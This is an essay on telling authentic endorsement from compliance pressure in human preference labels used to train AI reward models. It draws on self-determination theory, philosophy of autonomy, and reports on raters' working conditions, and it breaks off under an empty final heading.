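# Separating authentic endorsement from compliance pressure in human preference data

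## How preference labels are made and why people choose as they do

Preference data record people's choices between an AI model's answers to the same question. Developers use them to train models on qualities that no automatic test can score, such as tact or clarity. A rater usually sees two answers and picks the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label.

A label may express endorsement, meaning that the rater would, on reflection, stand behind the judgement as their own. But a rater may also pick an answer because choosing the other would make them feel guilty, because they fear that a reviewer will reject their work, or because they have guessed what the employer expects. The dataset looks the same in each case. Psychologists have spent decades trying to distinguish motives that people regard as their own from those they experience as pressure, mainly in research on self-determination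 theory. The questionnaires from that research might also help to sort preference labels.

### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his father has stage-four pancreatic cancer and asks how long his father is likely to live. The model produces two answers. The blunt one says that most people with this diagnosis live less than a year. The cautious one says that survival varies, gives no figure, and suggests questions for the oncologist. Neither answer is false. A rater chooses the cautious one.

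*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of how such a choice is used in training. It describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. First, forty contractors, selected partly by a screening test, wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors compared answers the model had written, and the team used these comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model so that its later answers would score higher.

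The label about the dying father enters at the second step, as one row containing the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. A single row has almost no effect. But if raters choose cautious answers to many questions about illness, the reward model learns to score caution highly, and the language model then gives cautious answers to questions no rater saw. A modest amount of such data can change a model a great deal. For example, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

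Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers. They also recruited raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original raters did. This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of forty individuals. It is weaker evidence about compliance pressure, because people who do the same job can agree by making the same guess about what their employer wants as easily as by having the same tastes.

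Developers still use human preference labels. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers on outside platforms who help improve the models through "preference selection" and other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and adds that chats on which users leave feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, may also enter training. AI models now supply some preference labels too. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that outsiders do not know the balance between the two sources in the latest models.

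In Lambert's account, a developer typically buys labels from a specialist vendor, and the two agree on long written instructions that set priorities and cover awkward cases. Whether following such an instruction counts as pressure depends on what the label is supposed to express. The vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches. A small contract may cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a good part of the early batches because of poor quality. Raters therefore work for someone who inspects their labels and can reject them. Lambert lists the effect of these working conditions on the labels among the field's open questions.

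Raters can often record more than a bare choice. Anthropic's early system gave them space for notes and an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Developers reduced the scale to a binary signal before training the reward model, which discarded the strength of the rater's preference. The binary signal also omits any doubt about whether either answer was good, since the chosen answer only has to be better than the other. The rater's reason for choosing was never included in the comparison's data row.

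### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a single number, its reward, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards. For a question $x$ with possible answers $A$ and $B$, the probability that a rater chooses $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

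where $r(x,A)$ is the reward of answer $A$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters: adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, so a score has no meaning on its own.

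Nobody observes the rewards directly. A neural network has to estimate them from the labels, and for each label it incurs a penalty of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the chosen answer and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. Suppose that the network currently puts the cautious answer ahead by 1. A label in favour of caution then costs it 0.31, and a label in favour of bluntness costs it 1.31. Training adjusts the network until the total penalty over all the labels is as small as possible.

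The formula treats every label as a noisy measurement of an underlying preference. When a rater picks the answer with the lower reward, the formula treats that choice as random error. Using it doesn't require believing that people literally judge this way. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and doesn't claim that human values are really single numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the assumptions that labels are independent of one another and unaffected by the individual rater, but warns that real data often break the assumptions. If a nervous rater picks the cautious answer a hundred times, the formula counts those choices as a hundred independent measurements.

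Pressure that always pushes raters the same way biases preference labels, unlike random noise, which tends to cancel out. Suppose 100 raters would, on reflection, divide evenly between the blunt and the cautious answer. If a few click the wrong button at random, the split stays close to 50–50 and the estimated difference in reward stays close to zero. But if 20 of the 50 who favour the blunt answer choose the cautious one because they fear a reviewer, the count becomes 70 to 30, and the best-fitting difference in reward is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85 in favour of caution. A group in which 70 people sincerely preferred the cautious answer would produce the same figure. Hiring a thousand raters under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

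Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, even when the data do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, minimising the training penalty brings the model's predicted probabilities as close to the choice probabilities in the data as the formula allows. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If the data do fit the formula, the best possible reward model reproduces those probabilities exactly. The result holds however the choices came about, so a reward model estimates what raters choose under the conditions in which they worked. Those conditions include instructions, cultural context and time pressure (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

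### Kinds of motivation

Economists have long discussed the gap between choosing and preferring. In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert traces it to Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same as a preference, and to Albert Hirschman, who pointed out in 1984 that people also have preferences about their own preferences. Self-determination theory is a psychological account of the same gap. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed it from the observation that people differ in the kind of motivation they have as well as the amount.

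Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, illustrate the point with homework. One student does it only because he fears his parents' punishment. Another does it because she believes it will help her in the career she has chosen. Both act for the sake of some further result, and both may work equally hard, but her case involves "personal endorsement and a feeling of choice" and his is "mere compliance with an external control". The theory arranges motives of this sort by how far the person experiences the action as their own. In the order of the theory, with a reason that a rater might have for choosing the cautious answer about the father's cancer, they are:

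- Amotivation: having no real intention to act, because one sees no value in the activity, feels unable to do it or does not expect it to achieve anything. The rater thinks that nobody will ever use the labels and clicks on the cautious answer because it is on the left.
- External regulation: acting for a reward, or to avoid punishment or disapproval from others. The rater expects a reviewer to mark the blunt choice as an error and is afraid of losing the work.
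- Introjected regulation: acting to avoid guilt or shame, or to protect one's self-esteem. The rater thinks that the man deserves a figure but would feel heartless for choosing the answer that gives him one.
- Identified regulation: acting because one judges the action personally important. The rater believes that people should hear a prognosis from a doctor who knows the patient.
- Integrated regulation: acting on a value that one has examined and brought into accord with one's other values and sense of self. The rater, a former hospice nurse, long ago worked out how honesty and gentleness fit together at a deathbed, and the cautious answer is how she would speak to the family herself.
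- Intrinsic motivation: doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. The rater likes comparing how two texts handle a hard subject, and finds the cautious one more absorbing to read.

The last example is a little forced, because interest better explains why someone compares two answers carefully than why they pick one of them.

Controlled motivation comprises external and introjected regulation, while autonomous motivation comprises identified and integrated regulation along with intrinsic motivation. Introjected regulation counts as controlled even though its pressure comes from inside the person. A rater acting out of guilt could truthfully report that nobody had pressured them. Yet people who act from introjection feel pressured, and in Ryan and Deci's account they do not experience the action as fully part of themselves. The theory calls this an external perceived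 locus of causality, meaning that the action seems to the person to start from somewhere other than their own will. *Designing for Sustained Motivation* (Alberts, Lyngs and Lukoff, 2024) gives the example of a child who practises the violin for fear that the teacher will shout. Such a child may practise diligently even when alone.

The order is one of degree, and people can take up a rule at any point along it. They can also slide back. Ryan and Deci describe a person who valued an activity, came under a controlling mentor, and then continued only because of outside demands. Surroundings affect how far people make a rule their own. In a 1994 experiment that Ryan and Deci report, Deci and three colleagues asked people to do a dull task. Those who received a meaningful rationale, with some respect for their autonomy, tended to take on the task's value. In controlling conditions people internalised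 less, and what they did internalise tended to stop at introjection. By analogy, two raters could follow the same instruction about medical questions, one out of conviction and the other out of guilt, depending on how the vendor had presented it. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiment didn't involve judging AI answers.

Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, acknowledge that most intentional behaviour has several motives at once. The hospice nurse may hold her view sincerely and also worry about the reviewer. Howard, Gagné and Bureau, in *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation*, found support for the broad ordering of kinds of motivation across 486 samples, but this doesn't settle whether questionnaires can separate every kind from its neighbours.

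Those samples mostly concern why people study, work or exercise. Interpreting a preference label requires knowing something narrower, such as why the rater chose the cautious answer over the blunt one, and a questionnaire about motivation at work does not measure that. Nearly all professional raters work for pay, but that alone casts no doubt on any particular choice, just as a plumber who works for money can still have an honest opinion about which of two pipes is better. A similar confusion has arisen when applying the theory to app design. Alberts and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that used it to design apps for changing habits, and found that designers often made people keener on the app, when the theory's purpose was to help them value the new habit.

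### The proposal

The theory suggests a procedure for preference data. Researchers would ask raters why they chose each answer and treat external or introjected reasons as a warning that the label may not express endorsement. They would then remove such labels from the training data or give them less weight.

No published study appears to have asked raters why they chose each label and then discarded the labels given under pressure. The case for doing so has to draw on related evidence about questionnaires, how survey respondents behave under pressure, and what happens when developers filter raters for other reasons. Asking for a reason looks easy, since a screen with room for an eight-point scale and a notes box has room for one more question. Using the answers to discard labels is doubtful, because a pressured label is one that would have been different without the pressure, and a rater's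 reason is at best a clue to that. A rater who fears the reviewer may also independently think that the cautious answer is better. She would have chosen the same label without the reviewer, so discarding it would lose a judgement that she endorses.

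## Deciding what a label is supposed to express

A rater's motives matter only if the label is meant to express her own view. Developers may reasonably want her to do something else, such as apply a company policy correctly. In that case, a choice that goes against her opinion is not a defect.

### Three aims

For the earlier question about the father's pancreatic cancer, a developer could ask the rater which answer she herself prefers, which complies with a written policy on medical questions, or which most people in her country would accept. She might say, without contradicting herself, that she prefers the blunt answer but thinks the cautious one better fits both the policy and public opinion. A dataset that records only her click does not show which question she was answering.

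Raters can set their own opinions aside if the instructions are detailed enough. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or non-hateful. One group was asked, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Its members agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Another group was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and received detailed guidelines. Its kappa was 0.78. A control group answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15, so the higher agreement came from the guidelines rather than the impersonal wording. Because the groups were random, the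 raters with guidelines probably held opinions as varied as everyone else's, but they followed the guidelines instead, as they had been asked to do.

Deference is a fault in labels meant to record raters' own preferences, because it replaces their views with someone else's. Raters asked to apply a rule, however, are supposed to defer to it. Pressure can still make their labels wrong. For example, a frightened rater might reject any answer that mentions death when the policy forbids only survival figures. But a supervisor can find that mistake by comparing the label with the policy, without asking about the rater's motives.

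A rater who judges what her community accepts must also set her own taste aside, this time to guess what other people think. The philosopher Steve Coyne points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that a developer can also learn a community's standards by recruiting a representative group and asking all its members for their own views. Deference is then a fault again, because if the members all report what they suppose the others think, the poll can miss a view that most of them hold but keep quiet about. Coyne also argues that a representative group might have some authority over how a model behaves, as a small legislature would, even if its members know no more than the developer. That authority also depends on the members being free to disagree with the people who hired them.

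Developers often leave unclear whose judgement a label should express. Coyne thinks the InstructGPT team mostly used raters to extend its own judgement. The team wrote that it was aligning the model to "our preferences", and it used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff when selecting raters. Yet one of its instructions was simply to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take this as a request for company policy, her own opinion or the community's, and Coyne expects such instructions to produce labels that mix these. Anthropic's early team let raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit" and did not filter them for agreement, but it also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted the raters' judgement with the researchers' own. If a developer asks raters for their own views and then drops raters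 who disagree with its staff, it creates pressure to comply, which a motive questionnaire would later have to detect.

Coyne recommends dividing a task into parts and choosing an aim for each. In the cancer example, whether most patients live less than a year is a question of fact, best left to people with medical knowledge. The developer can decide the tone because it owns the product. Reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot should volunteer a prognosis at all, and the developer could either decide this itself or consult a representative group. Filtering labels by motive makes the most sense when the developer consults the group.

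### Motive and counterfactual definitions

Suppose a developer does want raters' own preferences. Calling a label pressured means claiming that the rater would have chosen differently without the pressure. This counterfactual claim is different from the claim that pressure was her motive. Often both are true, but either can be true without the other.

A rater comparing two summaries of a news article, one of which gets a date wrong, might be so anxious about the next quality audit that she thinks only about which summary the auditor will have marked as correct. She picks the accurate one. Without the audit, she would have read the article, noticed the wrong date and made the same choice, so her fear did not change the label.

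The anxious rater's case reverses a kind of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used in his work on moral responsibility. As Greenspan describes those examples, a person acts for his own reasons, but other causes, unknown to him, would have produced the same act anyway. The anxious rater acts because of the pressure, though her own reasons would have led her to do the same thing without it.

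For the opposite case, suppose raters are comparing summaries of a news article, and the vendor threatens to dismiss anyone who does not read the original. A rater who usually skims reads it properly, discovers that the livelier summary contains an invented quotation, and chooses the duller one because she cares about accuracy. Her motive for the choice is identified regulation. But without the threat she would have chosen the livelier summary, so the label is pressured by the counterfactual definition, even though it is better than the one she would have given otherwise. Pressure to work carefully differs from pressure to reach a particular verdict, and a developer looking for pressured labels has to specify which kind it means.

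Researchers also need different evidence for the two claims. Raters may be able to report their motives, but researchers have to remove or vary a pressure to learn what raters would have chosen without it.

### The argument for filtering

The proposal to filter preference labels by motive rests on four premises:

1. Preference labels should express endorsement.
2. An introjected motive, such as avoiding guilt, marks the absence of endorsement.
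3. Questionnaires can detect introjected motives behind particular labels.
4. Removing those labels, or giving them less weight, improves the reward model.

Only data can settle the last two. The first two concern what labels are for and what it means to endorse a choice, and we can test them with examples.

The premise about endorsement holds only where developers want raters' own preferences, and even there researchers usually check less than it requires. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that every rater has a preference and that the task captures it. They sort responses into non-attitudes, preferences constructed on the spot, measurement artefacts, and genuine preferences. They do not present these categories as exhaustive, and none covers a rater who suppresses a clear opinion. Their signs of a genuine preference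 include giving the same answer at a later date and under a different wording. Consistency is not enough to establish endorsement, because a rater who suppresses an opinion out of a stable fear of reviewers could pass both tests.

In self-determination theory, the premise about introjection is close to a definition. In the abstract of *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006), Ryan and Deci describe the opposite of autonomy as controlled regulation, or "regulation that occurs without self-endorsement", as if the two phrases meant the same thing. Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan likewise write in *The index of autonomous functioning* (2012) that autonomy involves standing behind what one does, and that feelings of pressure and control "mark its absence".

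Weinstein and her colleagues developed a questionnaire with a sample of 1,432 people and found that a sense of authorship over one's actions and a susceptibility to control loaded in opposite directions on a single underlying factor (0.79 and −0.71). So people who generally feel pushed around tend to feel less authorship over what they do. But these scores measure general tendencies, so they don't show whether guilt and endorsement can both motivate the same choice.

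### What makes an attitude one's own

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly when a motive is a person's own. Frankfurt began from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. If he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. On this account, a desire is a person's own if they want it to move them. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, calls this identification: people accept some of the motives they find in themselves and treat others as intruders. In his view, merely having a desire gives a person no reason to act on it, and they must still decide whether to accept it. A rater who feels a pang of guilt about the blunt answer faces a similar decision. Introjection corresponds to the case in which she acts on the guilt without having accepted it as a guide.

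Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only one more desire. If a craving needs approval before it counts as the person's own, the approval seems to need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had tried to stop this regress with the idea of a decisive commitment, which Watson called arbitrary. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded the idea was "terribly obscure". In his 2004 lectures, Frankfurt treated identification as the default. On this view, people's motives are ordinarily their own unless they dissociate themselves from them, so the series of approvals need not begin. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later accounts stop the regress but finds other faults in them.

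That reply would make a questionnaire simpler, because researchers would only need to ask whether a rater objects to being moved by guilt. It also sets a low bar for endorsement, since Frankfurt counts a motive as accepted even if the person consents to it "in weary resignation". A rater who was tired of struggling with her fear of reviewers would then count as endorsing the labels she chose out of fear, and few developers would want to treat those labels as her considered preferences.

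The manipulation objection is more serious, because pressure can shape a person's approval as well as their desires. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. If higher-order desires determine which wishes are authentic, her wish to obey is authentic and her reluctance is not. Friedman and Colburn find this implausible. It is at least as natural to think that the reluctance is her own and that others instilled the wish to obey.

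Gerald Dworkin, another philosopher who held a view of this kind, defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that he dropped the explicit requirement that people identify with their desires, partly in response to the objection that people do not approve of everything that is authentically theirs. He required only that they be able to ask whether they identify with them. Most raters surely have this capacity, but that is little evidence about any particular label, since a rater who can examine her motives may still click out of fear at the end of a long shift.

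John Christman addressed manipulation by looking at how a desire arose. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) sets out Christman's conditions. The person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. Their lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. If the obedient wife accepted her training only because she had no chance to question it, her wish to obey does not meet these conditions. The conditions do not require a further layer of approval, but they leave open how to establish that someone's reflection was free enough.

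Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences concerns a subtler influence. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He does not know that his preference has changed because the grapes are out of reach. Colburn argues that the problem is covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. Deliberately adjusting one's wishes to what is possible, which Elster called character planning, is harmless by comparison and may even support autonomy.

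Suppose reviewers have rejected every joke a rater approved, and after some months she finds jokes in answers irritating. Her case resembles character planning if she sees what has happened and is content to adapt, but it resembles the fox's if the change depends on her not seeing it. In the second case, she will sincerely say that jokes are out of place, and a motive questionnaire will record an identified reason, so this kind of adaptation would get past the filter.

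Frankfurt's account is also difficult to apply because it concerns desires, while many labels are judgements. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) argues that the account does not readily extend to beliefs, since it is unpromising to say that a belief is one's own because one wants to have it. A rater may wish survival rates were higher and still believe the published figure. For such judgements, it makes more sense to ask whether she would stand by the label after considering the evidence than whether she likes being a person who gives it.

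### Four hard cases

A rater rejects an answer that contains a racist joke. She would feel guilty if she approved it, and she also believes that such jokes are wrong. If she were asked about guilt, she would truthfully report an introjected motive. But she accepts the guilt, which comes from her own conviction, and she would reject the answer even if she felt none. Similarly, Frankfurt's willing addict is glad to have his craving, though it would move him even if he weren't. Scanlon explains that the addict acts freely because he wants the desire he acts on, even though it is a coincidence that he wants it. In the same way, the rater's guilt might be strong enough to determine the label by itself, and the label would still be her own.

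The premise about introjection is therefore false as it stands. A more defensible version is that an introjected motive counts against endorsement when the rater has no accepted reason for the same choice. The difference matters in practice because questionnaire studies find that introjected and identified motives often occur together. People also tend to feel guilty about things they care about. A filter that removed every label motivated by guilt would probably affect moral questions most, discarding many labels that express sincere convictions.

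Another rater follows a policy that chatbots should not state survival figures. She did not write the policy and would have preferred the blunt answer if it didn't exist, but she thinks it is sensible and applies it willingly. Some philosophers hold that people who act under another's command are not autonomous, even if they accepted the command freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the usual objection that this view restricts autonomy to ways of life that a particular theory approves of. Self-determination theory is more permissive. Weinstein and her colleagues distinguish autonomy from independence, because people can depend on others willingly. By that standard, the rater is acting autonomously.

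Her label is still poor evidence of which answer she prefers. She endorses following the policy, but she may think it gives the wrong result in this case. The label is correct if the developer wanted the policy applied, but misleading if it wanted her own preference, even though her motive is good. A questionnaire about motives would not reveal the problem unless it also covered what she was endorsing.

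Suppose a man's childhood teachers beat pupils for contradicting their elders. After years of reflection as an adult, he condemns the beatings but believes that older people should be corrected gently, which fits his other values. He prefers an answer that corrects an elderly user tactfully to one that does so brusquely. Self-determination theory classes this as integrated regulation, the most autonomous form of extrinsic motivation. Frankfurt would also count the preference as the man's own, since what matters for Frankfurt is how people now manage themselves, "not the story of how we came to be" where we are. Christman's conditions give a less certain answer. The boy might well have resisted the norm if he had not been too afraid to question it, but the man's later reflection is arguably also part of how the norm developed, and he did not resist it then.

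The counterfactual definition is awkward here, because without the beatings he might never have acquired the norm and might have chosen the brusque answer. But the same reasoning would cast doubt on nearly everyone's labels, since no person is self-made, as Christman observed in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Discounting labels because of the rater's upbringing would also exclude the views of people who have lived under oppression. Serene Khader's *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) argues that theories that make autonomy depend on good social conditions lead to perverse conclusions about the very people they are meant to help. For preference data, it is better to look only for pressures in the rating job itself, such as the fear of having work rejected, and to keep this man's label.

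Suppose a rater sincerely believes that herbs cure cancer and prefers an answer that tells a patient to give up chemotherapy for a herbal diet. Nobody has pressed him to choose it, and he would defend it on reflection, so his label fully expresses endorsement. But training on it could teach a model to give advice that kills someone. A colleague who shares his belief chooses the answer recommending chemotherapy because she is afraid that a reviewer will reject the other one. A filter that removes labels given from controlled motives, such as this fear, would discard her label and keep his.

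An endorsed label accurately records what a rater thinks, but it may still be false or unsafe. The record is valuable only where the rater's opinion should count. A rater's opinion about whether chemotherapy works should not count unless the rater has relevant expertise, so a developer would do better to have oncologists check those answers than to ask raters about their motives.

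## Where pressure on raters comes from and how far it moves answers

An employer can influence labels at every stage of the job, from choosing whom to hire to deciding whose contract to end. Most of the evidence for how this happens comes from related data work, such as labelling images or flagging hate speech. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which proposes audits of raters' working conditions, cites well-documented strain in large-scale data work but finds that direct evidence from preference ranking "remains limited". Researchers can therefore show that raters work under pressure much more easily than they can estimate how many preference labels the pressure changes.

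### Selection and guidelines

Selecting raters by their agreement with the researchers changes who supplies the labels, even if no rater's opinions change. Suppose the researchers favour caution, and applicants are evenly split between preferring cautious and blunt answers. If 80% of those who prefer caution pass a test of agreement, but only 40% of those who prefer bluntness do, two-thirds of the people hired will favour caution. If they label sincerely, none of their labels will count as pressured under the counterfactual definition, and a questionnaire about motives will reveal no problem. The reward model will still learn a preference for caution that the applicants as a whole did not have.

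The InstructGPT team screened applicants in this way in 2022. It checked agreement, as Coyne notes, and also scored answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a "super group" of raters whom Menick and colleagues used because they agreed closely with experts. Anthropic instead looked for good writers and found that its raters agreed only 63% of the time. These projects set different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of screening. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta tested whether applicants' judgements matched its guidelines on sensitive topics, though *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that the tests may not have covered the people who supplied preference labels.

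Once raters are hired, written guidelines can move their labels in any direction the developer chooses. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked guides for contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. A contractor reads the user's message, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several answers. One guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". OpenAI also uses this work to make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as a person, so a contractor who enjoys flattery should mark down an answer she likes, and her label then reflects OpenAI's policy rather than her taste.

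The rating screen can add to the influence of the guidelines. Lambert points out that a scale with an even number of steps has no option for a tie. A rater who finds two answers equally good must still choose one, and a phrase she remembers from the guidelines may be enough to decide her choice.

### Tests, pay and audits

Employers often hide test questions in ordinary work and decide the answers in advance. A rater cannot tell which items are tests, so she has a reason to treat every item as one. This does little harm when the right answer is beyond dispute, but on a contested question it pulls her towards the employer's answer.

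Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, describe how workers label data when they know the client has a fixed answer in mind. They interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients and collected 210 sets of instructions, mainly from three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina. Gonzalo, who flagged hateful posts, said that clients would mark his work wrong if he called something hateful and they disagreed. His example was the phrase "kick the latinos out", which he expected the client to consider acceptable, though a Latino would read it differently. In his case the pressure favoured leniency, so pressure does not always make labels more cautious.

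Workers also share what they learn about such tasks. One guide that circulated among them, for a task on hateful text, began by promising tips on how to avoid a ban. These guides help people who read little English, but they also create a shared norm among raters. The labels are then no longer independent, and a thousand of them may reflect one guide writer's guess about what the client will accept.

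Tying pay to agreement with other raters gives each of them a reason to predict the others. Say that a rater earns a bonus $b$ whenever her label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague, and that she expects the colleague to pick the cautious answer with probability $q$. Choosing the cautious answer earns her $bq$ on average, and choosing the blunt one earns her $b(1-q)$. If expressing her own view is worth $v$ to her, then even though she prefers the blunt answer she will choose the cautious one whenever

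$$b(2q-1) > v.$$

With a bonus of 10 cents and $q = 0.8$, conforming is worth 6 cents a label. Everyone who expects a cautious majority has the same incentive, so a 60–40 split of opinion can produce nearly unanimous labels. Most raters may even privately favour bluntness but conform because they think the others don't. The threat of dismissal works in the same way but involves more money. If each mismatch raises the chance of losing 400 dollars' worth of work by one in a thousand, it costs the rater 40 cents on average.

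The fieldwork documents penalties for disagreeing with the client more clearly than penalties for disagreeing with colleagues. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of labelling misogynistic tweets, notes that clients on crowdwork platforms can reject work and refuse to pay for it. One set of instructions that Miceli and Posada collected says the client values workers' "individual opinion", but ends with the warning "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid." Platforms released earnings only above a minimum of 5 to 12 dollars, and workers banned before reaching it lost the money. One woman with diabetes had no other income and had to buy her own insulin, so she had far more to lose from a rejected label than a student earning pocket money.

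Audits put the same pressure on raters even when their work contains no hidden tests. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two image-labelling firms, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. Reviewers checked the labels, then quality analysts checked them again, and some large clients gave the same data to several firms and compared the results. People at both firms told the researchers, in varying words, that quality meant doing what the client expects.

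People who rate chatbots also work under close supervision. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. She took work with Mercor, which sells training data, and had to install monitoring software on her computer. Her first project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. On the next one, she assessed chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Because she had just seen one project end, she kept working until she had to sleep.

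Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several OpenAI contractors were dismissed for using AI to do their work. The threat of dismissal for this protects the data, because a choice made by an AI system is not the rater's. At GlobalLogic, a firm that helps train Google's Gemini, almost 250 people lost their jobs in September 2025 after several had complained about pay, according to the news agency AFP. Neither report shows that anyone lost work over an unpopular preference label, but a rater who hears about such dismissals has a reason to avoid standing out.

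Time limits probably push labels in a different direction. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Of those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. A union has an interest in publicising bad conditions, so these figures are better evidence that hurry is common than of how common it is. A rushed rater has no particular reason to favour caution and may instead go by whatever is visible at a glance, such as an answer's length or neat formatting. Lambert lists both among the known biases in preference data.

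### Guesses and norms

Raters guess when rules are missing or unclear. At the Argentine firm, a team had to classify vehicles in footage from a petrol station as a trial for a possible client. The client had left the categories to them, but Nati, a quality analyst, said they still tried to guess "what the client would value the most". Her colleague Elisabeth remembered an earlier project on which she had been sure of her labels until the client rejected them. She concluded, "I had been wrong all along".

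Elisabeth seems to have both submitted to the client's view and adopted it, so she might truthfully say she felt no pressure. Miceli and her colleagues found that most workers at the two firms considered the labels self-evident. Some also preferred clear rules and felt overwhelmed without them, so deference was not always unwelcome. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) similarly concludes that workers tend to judge ambiguous cases from the client's standpoint, but it relies on the same fieldwork and so adds no independent support.

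Some people who rate chatbots know too little to guess what a particular client wants. Katya's managers called the developer only "the client" and did not tell her what the project was for. A worker quoted in The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (September 2025) said that raters received as little information as possible and that guidelines changed too quickly to apply consistently. Such raters may fall back on a general idea of how a chatbot ought to sound, which is probably polite and careful. This is an inference from their circumstances, and the interviews don't establish it.

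Norms about sensitive subjects can affect labels even when no rule applies. A rater may reject a harmless joke about religion because approving it would be awkward to explain to a reviewer. This pressure usually favours the answer that is easier to defend, which depends on the client. In a racism-labelling task, Miceli and Posada found an image that mocked Jews by alluding to the Holocaust. They considered it plainly antisemitic, but the client had told workers not to count such content as racist.

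People may also change their answers when they know an AI system will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite studies by Treiman, Ho and Kool in which people sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach a system desirable norms. In one series of experiments, participants could accept a proposed split of some money or reject it and leave both sides with nothing. They rejected unfair offers more often when they knew their choices would train an AI system. They may well have endorsed the norm of fairness they were teaching, but their choices were a poor guide to which offers they would otherwise have accepted.

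### Moving raters' answers on purpose

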